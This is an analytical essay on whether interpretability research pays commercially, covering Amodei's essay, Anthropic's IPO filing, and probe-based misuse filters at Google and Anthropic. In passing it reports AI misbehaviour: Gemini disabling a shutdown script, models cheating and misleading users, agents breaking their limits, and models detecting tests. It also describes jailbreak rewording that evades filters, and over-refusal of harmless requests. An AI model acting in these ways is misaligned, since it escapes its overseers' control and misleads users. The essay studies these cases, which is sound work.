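The table can't settle whether it would satisfy the rule. The part of the score that no feature accounts for set this applicant back as much as the missed payments did, and the lender can't give "everything else" as a reason. That part could be large, since Anthropic's sparse autoencoders left up to 35% of the variation in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations unexplained, though a share of the activations isn't the same as a share of a decision.

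The labels might also be wrong. If the feature for interrupted employment responds mostly to maternity leave, the letter is inaccurate and the lender is penalising women, which the Act forbids. Finally, the table assumes the effects add up. In a real model, a missed payment might matter only when the loan is large, and then neither feature alone is the reason.

The lender also has cheaper methods. It could delete the missed payments from a copy of the application, run the model again and see how far the score rises, which requires no access to the model's activations. Or it could use the language model only to extract figures from payslips and bank statements, and leave the decision to a conventional scorecard, which produces reasons automatically. A feature-level account would have to beat these methods to be worth paying for. It would probably have the best chance of doing so by finding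 an influence that nobody thought to vary, such as the one from maternity leave. That would be valuable to applicants and to a lender afraid of being sued, but as a check on the model, it would not change the letter to the applicant.

Amodei cites no statute or country, and his claim is too strong for American mortgages. US law is an obstacle to decisions that a lender can't accurately explain. Interpretability may one day remove that obstacle, but lenders can also avoid it by limiting the model's role.

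### The critics

People worried about AI risk had mixed feelings about the essay. Some had doubted that interpretability would do much for AI companies' products, and they took the remark about a commercial advantage as a reason to reconsider, to the extent that they trusted Amodei's judgement. But the remark is weaker evidence that interpretability improves capabilities. A bank might pay more for a model whose decisions it could explain, even if the model were no more powerful. Anthropic would then profit without the spillover into capabilities that people feared from the research on induction heads.

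Critics also thought Amodei overstated the evidence. He describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several other teams tried to find it. He reports that multiple teams succeeded and that some "productively applied interpretability tools". One objection was that the tools had no obvious advantage over other methods in that exercise, and that Google DeepMind was already giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority because simpler techniques did better. Amodei's account may be accurate, but it is weak evidence for the tools' value unless we know how the teams would have done without them.

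Strad exaggerated Amodei's sentence when he summarised it. He wrote that Anthropic compared teams that had interpretability tools with teams that didn't, and that several teams succeeded because of the tools, but Amodei claims neither. Strad was a sympathetic reader trying to explain the research, yet he described a controlled experiment that favoured it. Casper had worried about this kind of exaggeration after Anthropic's 2024 paper.

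Another disputed passage concerns deception. Amodei wrote that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in realistic settings, because people can't catch models "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. Critics answered that recent models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had visibly cheated on tasks and misled users. Amodei did mention behaviour that looks vaguely like cheating on a test, but considered it more degenerate than dangerous. Later events have weakened this part of the essay. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, AI companies disclosed a string of cases from July 2026 onwards in which their agents had acted outside the limits set for them, including a break-in at the software platform Hugging Face. Outsiders learned of the danger in these cases from what the agents did, whereas Amodei had expected the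 "smoking gun" to come from looking inside a model.

The most fundamental objection was that Amodei presents a short-term advantage in a race as if it were safety. He opens his essay with the claim that "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it". Critics pointed out that he doesn't argue for this claim there, and that it is convenient for the head of a company in the race. If he is right, it may be good for a comparatively careful company to have a more attractive product, because somebody will build these systems anyway. If he is wrong, the same advantage helps fund a race that governments could have slowed, and the research helps make the race look responsible, as Segerie had feared. Interpretability findings cannot settle whether he is right.

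### Whether self-interest can recruit rivals

After describing the commercial advantage Anthropic hopes to gain from interpretability, Amodei advises competitors to invest more in it themselves if they "don't want this to happen". This advice makes more sense as an attempt to use rivals' self-interest to spread interpretability research than as an attempt to protect Anthropic's advantage. A company that doesn't care about deceptive AI may still invest in interpretability to avoid losing banks and insurers to Anthropic, and the resulting tools could later help catch a deceptive model.

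Amodei's precedent was a policy tying stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he said that Anthropic was the first AI company to publish one and that the others followed within a few months. This is his own account, and it doesn't show how much difference the copied policies made. Those policies were also cheap to copy, whereas a serious interpretability team is expensive, so rivals would presumably wait until they were losing customers before responding.

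Customers may not pay for the kind of interpretability needed to detect deception. A mortgage lender needs up to four accurate reasons for an ordinary decision, from a model that has no cause to hide them. A company looking for deception needs to find something rare that the model may be concealing and, if it finds nothing, to have some confidence that nothing is there. If banks are satisfied with explanations of ordinary decisions, competition for their business could produce a lot of explanation software and very little progress on detecting deception. The defence is still the best one available to Amodei, and it works to the extent that the two problems share methods. They share some, since lenders and safety researchers both need accurate feature labels, and companies would have a reason to improve those labels if false explanations lost them business.

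### What Anthropic had to sell by late 2026

On 26 October 2026, eighteen months after the essay, Anthropic applied to sell its shares to the public. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the sale, is a good source on its commercial reasoning because the company had to tell investors what its customers were paying for. The form's cover describes Anthropic's legal structure as consistent with a commitment to "safety and responsibility".

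CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that nearly 12,000 organisations were spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. It attributes much of the company's sales growth to businesses using Claude to write software and handle office work. These are not the industries Amodei had singled out. Programmers can run their code to see whether it works, and office workers can read a memo, so neither group has much need for an account of the model's features. Some other customers, such as banks, may have chosen Claude because Anthropic could explain its decisions, but these totals can't show whether any did.

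The figures suggest that customers stay because the product is useful. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, the company reported a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, which means that a group of customers who had spent $100 a year earlier was now spending about $900, even counting those who had cut back or left. Many customers also have no long-term contract and can stop spending "at any time and for any reason", according to a company warning quoted in the Los Angeles Times' sceptical column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). A good reputation may persuade a firm to try Claude, but it probably doesn't explain a ninefold increase in spending among firms that already use it.

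Anthropic's IPO filing presents opacity as a danger. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* quotes a passage warning that misaligned systems, meaning systems with aims their makers didn't intend, could cause large-scale harm through "opaque or unsteerable behaviour" and erode trust. A year and a half earlier, in an optimistic essay, Amodei had presented the same opacity as a business opportunity for whoever overcame it first. Part of the difference is due to the type of document, since a company can be sued for failing to warn investors about a risk.

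The Hindustan Times article also reports that the prospectus calls safety work "resource-intensive", says its returns are unclear and gives no figure for its cost. Earlier that month Anthropic had said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety during a sample week in July. Interpretability's share must have been smaller if Anthropic counts it as safety work. But computing power is a poor measure of effort on interpretability because, as Amodei says in his essay, researchers can study many parts of it without huge computing resources.

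Anthropic has also invested in Goodfire, an interpretability start-up whose success Strad cites as proof that people are already making interpretability tools for commercial use. This investment is the clearest sign that somebody at Anthropic expects a market for these tools. But Anthropic may have simply wanted more people working on the problem, and Amodei mentions such investments in the essay as a way to speed up the research.

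### What a reputation for safety is worth

There is better evidence that Anthropic's general reputation for safety wins customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, writes that the company's focus on safety helped it gain ground among big companies, because many of the steps it took to prevent catastrophes also made its models more reliable and controllable. His example is the "constitution", a written set of principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. Anthropic could have written and used it without doing interpretability research. Kahn, the AI editor of *Fortune*, was reviewing a later essay by Amodei, which he called as much a very long marketing message as a call to action, though he added that this didn't make Amodei insincere.

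Amodei makes a similar claim. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises him as saying that businesses want models that are "easily controlled and understood". "Understood" might refer to interpretability, but managers who say they understand a piece of software usually mean that they know what it will do, and careful training and testing can give them that knowledge. The claim that safety sells comes here from a well-placed journalist and the company's chief executive. Even if that claim is true, it doesn't follow that interpretability sells.

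Interpretability research might help Anthropic's sales indirectly, by appealing to the public. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the filing's description of individual users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", since people who like Claude tend to press for it at work. If these users persuade their employers to adopt Claude, amusing the public with a demonstration like Golden Gate Claude becomes more profitable, even if most customers never notice the research behind it. It is unknown whether anyone who enjoyed that demonstration went on to persuade an employer.

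The same reputation has lost Anthropic at least one important customer. CNA reports that the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a national security risk and barred it as a supplier after the company refused to lift restrictions on how the American military could use its technology. The dispute did not involve interpretability research, which is a commercially safer way to show concern about AI because it imposes no conditions on the buyer.

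Investors are another audience. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound as normal as possible. He also reads the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow its most advanced work unless the whole industry does. If he is right, research that impresses recruits, such as four years of work with no commercial value, may worry shareholders. He attributes slower third-quarter sales growth mostly to rivals' models and disappointing versions of Claude, so on his account customers were judging the product.

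### The 2027 goal

Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the same essay, he said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. These are nearly the same achievement, so Anthropic's target was at least three years earlier than the dates he was betting on. He may have thought interpretability had to advance that quickly to keep up with AI, since he expected extremely powerful systems as early as 2026 or 2027.

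Passages that journalists have quoted from the filing suggest that much work remained in October 2026. Anthropic told investors that models may realise when they are being tested, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to the Hindustan Times. Amodei had wanted interpretability because a model can behave well while it is being tested, and a dependable scan would remove much of this limitation. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also reports a warning that AI systems that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them properly. Lawyers write such passages to cover the worst case, so they don't prove that the goal is out of reach, but they show that Anthropic wasn't prepared to tell investors the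 problem was nearly solved.

Even when the date arrives, it may be hard to tell whether the company has succeeded, because nobody has a list of everything wrong with a model against which to measure "most model problems". Anthropic could run a partial test based on the exercise with the planted flaw. One group would plant a hundred different flaws in copies of a model, mix in some unaltered copies, and give them all to investigators who have interpretability tools and to others who don't. Finding more than half the flaws with few false alarms would be a fair reading of "reliably detect most", and comparing the two sets of investigators would show how much the tools contributed. Planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own in training, so even a good result would leave some doubt, though a poor one would be hard to dismiss.

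## Probes as cheap filters in commercial chatbots

Interpretability's clearest commercial use so far is filtering chatbot conversations. Google and Anthropic use probes to pick out those that may involve weapons or cyberattacks. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read every conversation, which is expensive. Amodei expected interpretability to earn money by explaining a model's decisions to banks and other cautious customers, which these probes don't do.

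### What a probe computes and what it costs

A probe turns the activations for one token into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each activation, and w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight. The constant b is the negative of the probe's threshold, so b is −3 for the toy toxic gas probe, which had a threshold of 3. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1. The question about mixing cleaning products gives 5 − 3 = 2, which the sigmoid converts to 0.88. The question about carpet stains gives 2.4 − 3 = −0.6, which it converts to 0.35.

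A probe that reads one layer of 4,096 activations needs 4,096 multiplications per token and about as many additions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe at Anthropic that reads every layer, because it missed more when it read fewer. For a model with 46 layers of that size, the paper estimates that the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so even a small one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. That is about 21,000 times as many as the all-layer probe and a million times as many as the single-layer one. The probe reuses the chatbot's activations, so it adds almost no other computation.

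Cunningham and colleagues had to adapt the training because their labels applied to whole conversations, but the filter has to score a reply while the model is still writing it. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry homework, and only one becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would pull the probe's estimate of harm towards 50% throughout the shared opening. The researchers therefore weighted the training towards the tokens where that estimate was highest, so that the probe could rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time, which stops a single odd word from triggering the filter.

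A cheap probe makes too many mistakes to be the sole basis for refusing requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 9,999 innocent ones. A company can instead pass everything the probe flags to a larger classifier, which processes about 1% of the traffic at about 1% of the cost of running it on everything. If the larger classifier also wrongly flags 1% of innocent requests, and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, the company refuses about 100 innocent requests.

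### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders looked like a better basis for such a filter. A probe can rely on anything that happens to separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones, as the toy probe did with toxic gas. A classifier that used only a few labelled features from an autoencoder seemed less likely to do this, and so more likely to work on unfamiliar requests. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team tested this idea in an informal post.

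The researchers used Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model that anyone can download, and tried to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other collections, some worded in ways absent from the training prompts. The test set also contained harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request for synonyms of words in a harmful sentence. The score was AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

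The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Classifiers that used a single SAE feature did much worse. Classifiers that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected SAEs to have the advantage. The team then trained the SAEs further on chat conversations, in case their original training data had included too few, but this closed only about half the gap.

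To test whether the SAEs had lost information, the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations. On familiar test prompts, it scored about 0.002 below a probe trained on the real activations. On unfamiliar prompts, the gap was 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the one trained on more chat data. The SAEs had apparently discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

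These gaps aren't large, but when a simple probe does a task almost perfectly, there is little room for another method to do better. Smith and colleagues didn't think their own result justified changing direction, but they were persuaded when other groups found the same thing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) showed that simple methods could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had at first looked promising. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes the results as "substantially more negative" than those of an earlier version. Researchers at Anthropic, however, had found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology.

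SAEs helped Smith and colleagues find a fault in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. The team removed this and similar clues before the comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe, since it might otherwise have relied on them. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find such faults without an SAE, by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe responded to most strongly.

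The team decided to cut back its basic research on SAEs but kept them as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour. It said others should keep working on SAEs, though it speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

### What the retreat suggests about motive

Google DeepMind's researchers ran roughly the comparison that Casper had wanted from Anthropic, and published the result even though their SAEs lost. This is good evidence that publicity didn't determine what the team worked on, because a company that funded interpretability for publicity had a reason to continue working on SAEs. They had produced the field's most famous demonstration, and Google DeepMind had released a large set of its own, called Gemma Scope, for other researchers to use.

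It is weaker evidence about Google. The researchers chose the new direction, and outsiders can infer only that their managers allowed it. Admitting a failure also impresses other researchers, from whom a company recruits, and few customers would have noticed.

Four of the eight people who signed the post (Arthur Conmy, János Kramár, Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah) later helped write Google DeepMind's paper about probes in Gemini. If the company had wanted only a better filter, it could have taken the simple probe and disbanded the team. It apparently valued people who could work with activations, whichever method they used. That fits a commercial motive and a sincere interest in safety about equally well, but not a wish to keep an impressive method in the public eye.

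### Probes in Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to filter because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions, and much ordinary programming looks similar too.

The main difficulty was long prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several software projects. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so if 20 tokens score +5 each and 100,000 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each, the average is still about −1 and the prompt passes. Using the single highest score fixes this but leads to harmless prompts being flagged, since a few of a million harmless tokens will score high by chance. One probe of this kind flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Kramár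 and colleagues chose a design that takes a weighted average over 10 tokens at a time and uses the highest of those averages. They trained it only on short prompts, because training another probe on long ones had cost 22 times as much.

The table compares the selected probe with a simple averaging probe and with three Gemini models prompted to act as classifiers. In the overall error, which covers nine test sets, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed harmful request.

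| Method | Overall error | False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | Harmful requests missed, short prompts | Harmful requests missed, long prompts | Harmful requests missed after automatic rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
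| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 41.8% |
| Simple averaging probe | 6.18% | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |

In the results from Kramár and colleagues, the best probes came close to the larger language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They write at one point that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but their results put Flash and Pro ahead of every probe, though the differences are small and the uncertainty is wide.

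Combining the probe with a language model worked best. The system uses the probe's result when the score is very low or very high, and sends the uncertain cases in between to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than Flash or the probe alone, though the uncertainty is again wide. Even a combination that cost about one-fiftieth as much to run as Flash did better than Flash.

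Kramár and colleagues state that their findings "informed the successful deployment" of probes in the public versions of Gemini, and they thank the group at Google that installed them. This is one of the most direct documented routes from an interpretability team to a product. The paper's reported error rates come from test sets, so they don't show how often the live filter interferes with Gemini's users.

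### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are language models that it trains to block dangerous content, using artificial examples generated from written rules. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical warfare agents. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first version added 23.7% to the computing cost of running a model, and the new one adds about 1%. At those rates, a company that spends $100 million a year on running a chatbot would save almost $23 million a year by switching to the new version. The 1% figure is for Claude Opus 4, an expensive model, and would presumably be higher for a cheaper one.

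Cunningham and colleagues compared four filter designs. To measure security, they paid people to try to defeat each filter and counted the serious vulnerabilities, meaning methods that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (older filter = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious holes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filter, checking prompts and replies separately | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
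| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The probe cut the cost of screening by a factor of about eight. The design without one runs a small classifier on all traffic, at about a third of the cost of the larger classifier, and runs the larger one on about 10% of traffic. It therefore costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the larger classifier on everything. The probe costs almost nothing to run and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, which brings the figure down to 0.055. Anthropic advertises a 40-fold saving over the single classifier, but the remaining factor of more than five came from using two classifiers in sequence, newer models and more efficient software.

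The effect on refusals is less clearly a success. Anthropic says they fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from an earlier paper. In the new comparison, the older filter refuses 0.073%, so the fall is about a third. The two newer designs without a probe both refused less often than the one with it. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than their other classifiers. The probe seems to have saved Anthropic money without making Claude refuse less often.

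The evidence that the probe improved security is thin. The testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. If the new filter had the same rate of vulnerabilities as the design without a probe, they would have expected to find 1.7 in that many attempts, and would have found one or none almost half the time. A separate test on stored conversations gives better support. In that test, the probe and the larger classifier tended to make different mistakes, and their combined score missed less than either did alone. The final design therefore uses the probe both to choose which conversations to pass on and to contribute 55% of the score for those conversations.

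Cunningham and colleagues write that the system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a "shadow deployment" in December 2025, a term that normally means the filter classifies real traffic without acting on the results. The rate is therefore better evidence of how many users the filter would refuse than of how many it did refuse, though Anthropic's announcement describes the same month simply as "deployment".

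*Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, so it at least went through the peer review that Casper had accused Anthropic of avoiding. The announcement is more loosely worded, describing probes as a technique that "builds on our interpretability research" and comparing their output to "Claude's gut intuitions", which makes a weighted sum sound like insight into a mind. Kramár and colleagues trace linear probes to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, published five years before Anthropic existed. Anthropic's researchers improved the training and solved the practical problems, but a company with no interpretability team could have started from the 2016 paper.

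### The pragmatic turn and its critics

Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind explained their change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The podcast host Robert Wiblin had interviewed Nanda the previous July. In Wiblin's summary, Nanda no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but thought that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would, combined with other methods, help people "muddle through".

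The post gives disappointment as one reason. The team had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, measuring progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations from few features. Nobody knew how much accuracy was enough, or what greater accuracy would make possible. The team thought it had made "significant tactical errors" and had learned far more from trying SAEs on practical tasks. Another reason was that newer models showed behaviour worth investigating, such as deception, which older ones had not.

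The post therefore argues that researchers should pick a goal that matters for the safety of very powerful AI, find a task on today's models that measures progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. In one of the team's own cases, Gemini sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down in the middle of a series of maths problems. The researchers read the reasoning Gemini wrote before acting and found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations.

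Nanda's team reserves the term "mechanistic interpretability" for using a model's internals to understand or explain its behaviour. It puts other uses of the internals, such as monitoring for misuse, in a separate category it calls "model internals". By that definition, which agrees with the classification by Barez and colleagues, the team's most profitable work isn't mechanistic interpretability.

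In the post, the team denies that it changed course because it had to prove itself useful to Google. It says that it has a lot of autonomy and that people outside the AI companies, including Casper, had argued for much the same approach. The denial rests on the team's word, but the outside support is real, and some of it came before the change. Even so, a team that can show measurable results is easier to defend when a company sets its budget. The team could be sincere and still have chosen the course Google would have preferred.

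The critics worried more about science than about Google. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh argues that a field which tries both to learn how models work and to improve measured results will end up doing only the second. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, and the results then have to compete with those of methods that skip that effort. Research survives if it wins that competition, whether or not it teaches anyone anything. yogesh wants researchers to commit to one aim or the other.

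This describes what happened to SAEs better than what happened to probes, which won because they take so little extra effort. But the SAE experiment also supports the criticism. Smith and colleagues listed several possible reasons for their result. The model might not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few simple concepts, the SAEs might have missed the relevant ones, or "harmful" might depend too much on the labeller's judgement. They guessed that several of these were true but didn't settle which. A team that judged itself only by how well it detects harmful requests would have little reason to find out, although the answer would reveal something about how models represent intentions.

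A commenter on the post repeated the argument that nobody can foresee the uses of basic science, and doubted that Newton and Darwin would have got far if they had considered only work likely to be useful within ten years. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month, argues that trying to understand networks fully is worthwhile because researchers are finding increasingly simple and faithful accounts of parts of them.

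Nanda's team concedes some of this. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs, and they think some of the field should continue with it. They argue that most interpretability researchers already prefer such work, so the next one to choose a project should probably choose something practical. The team admits, though, that it finds it hard to tell how many people are really attempting full reverse-engineering.

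### Whether the filters reduce serious risks

Anthropic's filter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google's covers cyberattacks. A company's reputation would suffer badly if its chatbot contributed to either, so the company needs much the same filter to protect its brand as to protect the public.

Lowering a filter's cost can improve safety. Cunningham and colleagues write that the expense and the refusals of the first version limited its use. A company under pressure to cut prices will be more tempted to drop a filter that adds 25% to its computing costs than one that adds 1%, and it can more easily extend the cheaper one to all its models. The probe's effect on safety depends on what Anthropic would have done without it. The ratios in Anthropic's comparison imply that the design with two classifiers and no probe would have added about 7% to computing costs.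 If Anthropic would have paid that for the same coverage, the probe saved money but did little for safety, whereas it made the public safer if Anthropic would otherwise have protected fewer models or customers.

The filters work least well against persistent people, who may also be the most dangerous. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques, including combining a probe with a language model, do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their selected probe, used alone, missed twice as many automatically reworded requests as Flash did. Anthropic claims that a model's activations are harder to manipulate than its answers. Its tests are hard to compare with Google's because its filter reads both prompts and replies, while Kramár and colleagues studied only filters that read prompts. Someone whom both companies refuse can also download another model and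 run it without a filter, so the benefit depends partly on how much more the filtered models can do. The error rates measure how well the filters sort requests, not how much harm they prevent.

The filters also monitor users, while the danger Amodei wrote about comes from the model. A probe could in principle be trained to detect deception by the chatbot, but this requires labelled examples. Companies can collect or generate thousands of harmful requests. Convincing examples of a model deceiving people of its own accord are much scarcer, and Nanda's team thinks it would be reasonable to put off research on lie detection until better examples exist.

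## Using interpretability to train better models

Some researchers use a model's activations to change what it learns, by choosing its training examples, steering it while it trains, or rewarding it based on a probe's output. Safety and product value are hard to separate here, because a chatbot that invents fewer facts is both safer and easier to sell. This work may also ruin a detector that safety researchers want to keep, since a model can learn to pass the detector's checks without giving up the behaviour it was meant to catch.

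Christopher Potts thinks better models are the best answer to people who doubt the value of interpretability. He wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* in August 2025 for a meeting that Anthropic and the start-up Goodfire organised. Some sceptics say interpretability is only analysis, so any improvement that follows belongs to another field. Potts replies that this definition is too narrow, and that the field's best techniques tend to be ones researchers can use to improve models directly. His examples include induction heads, attention sinks, and the work of Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 used a new way of tracing a network's decisions to build a record-breaking image classifier.

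Potts also responds to the "bitter lesson" that computation tends to beat built-in knowledge. Early transformers labelled each word by its absolute position in the text. Researchers who studied what these models had learned found better schemes, which helped make today's very long prompts possible. Potts argues that more computation alone would not have fixed the old scheme. This is a fair reply, though it again depends on his broad definition of interpretability. The training methods below use features, directions and probes, so they count as interpretability even under a narrower definition.

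### Choosing training data by its features

Developers usually finish a chatbot by training it on sample conversations, some of which show it refusing harmful requests. These examples can't cover every kind of harmful request, so in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team used a sparse autoencoder to look for the missing kinds.

The team ran a sample of existing safety conversations through Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, and recorded which of about 65,000 features they activated. Each feature came with a written description, and a language model judged whether the feature was relevant to safety. Relevant features that no conversation had activated became targets. For each target, GPT-4 wrote a plain request that matched the description, then rewrote it in the disguised forms people use to get around a chatbot's rules. Another model wrote the replies, refusing harmful requests and answering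 harmless ones. The team kept an example only if it activated the target feature.

The team then trained copies of Qwen3-8B on 50,000 ordinary instructions and various mixtures of safety examples. Safety accuracy in the table is the average of the percentage of harmful requests a model refused and the percentage of harmless requests it answered.

| Safety examples in training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
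|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 artificial without targets | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 artificial aimed at missing features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With 8,000 safety examples, the feature-based method came within a point of the result from 120,000. *Qwen-Scope* presents this as better safety, but the whole gain over the other 8,000-example mixtures came from refusing fewer harmless requests, and the model helped with slightly more of the harmful ones. All the percentages are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 test requests of each kind. If so, the model helped with four to eight more harmful requests, which could be chance, and refused 28 fewer harmless ones, which probably isn't. Customers would notice the drop in refusals more than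 the public would.

The baseline of artificial examples without targets shows that extra artificial data wasn't enough by itself. A stronger baseline would be to ask a language model to list rare kinds of harm and write examples of each, which doesn't require a sparse autoencoder.

The Qwen team also put features directly into the training objective. Its models occasionally drift into Chinese while answering in another language. The feature for Chinese text rises shortly before this happens, so the team penalised the model whenever that feature rose above its usual level in non-Chinese text. In Qwen3-8B, the share of answers with stray Chinese fell from 0.96% to 0.66%, and a similar penalty cut stray Korean from 0.43% to 0.07%. A different penalty, used as a baseline, cut them to 0.70% and 0.23%. The feature-based penalty was therefore much better than the baseline for Korean but only slightly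 better for Chinese, although in a smaller model it clearly beat the baseline on both.

Steering was less successful in one attempt to use it in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and learns from a score for each. The team had hoped to steer the model towards good answers, but strengthening a feature couldn't make it reason correctly through several steps and sometimes made its writing worse. They switched to steering it into endless repetition, a rare fault, so that training could penalize it. Worse writing did no harm in these examples because the model was learning to avoid them.

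### Steering during training

Training data can also teach a model unwanted traits. A company might fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrower set of examples) on customer conversations and find that it has picked up the rudeness of some of the staff. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced a remedy called preventative steering, which seems counterintuitive because it adds the unwanted trait to the model during training. Chen and Arditi continued this work in Anthropic's fellowship programme with *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*.

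Researchers begin by prompting the model to answer questions in the manner of, for example, an evil character, and then in the opposite manner. They average the activations over each set of answers and subtract:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

A *persona vector* v is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. During fine-tuning, researchers add this vector to the activations h at one layer, replacing h with h + εv, where ε sets the strength of the steering. They stop adding it after training.

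The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that with the vector added, the model no longer needs to move in that direction to fit the data. Suppose fitting a set of cruel training texts requires a strength of 10 in the direction for cruelty, and the model starts at 2. Ordinary training raises the model's own strength to 10. If researchers add 8 during training, the model can stay at 2, and it remains there when they remove the vector. If they add 12, the total is 14, so training lowers the model's own strength to −2.

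*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) looked for this push in Qwen2.5-7B and found that steering reversed it, so that the training signal along the "evil" direction weakened the trait instead of strengthening it. When the researchers removed that part of the signal, steering still gave some protection, so the explanation is incomplete. Two of the four work at Goodfire.

Researchers fine-tuned a model on intensely malicious answers and had another language model score its later replies for evil from 0 to 100. The model scored 91.7 without protection and 33.3 with preventative steering. Steering with a random vector of the same length barely helped. But preventative steering did not beat inoculation prompting, a much simpler method that needs no access to activations and brought the score down to 31.6. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to be evil to the training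 prompts and removes it after training.

Steering worked better than inoculation prompting on a model that was already evil. When Grant and colleagues continued training such a model on the same malicious data, its evil score ended 61 points lower with steering than with unprotected training, but less than one point lower with inoculation prompting. Prompting worked better with a single fixed prompt than with three in rotation, but it still removed far less of the trait than steering. Here interpretability provided a benefit that prompting did not match, though a company would need it only after something had gone wrong.

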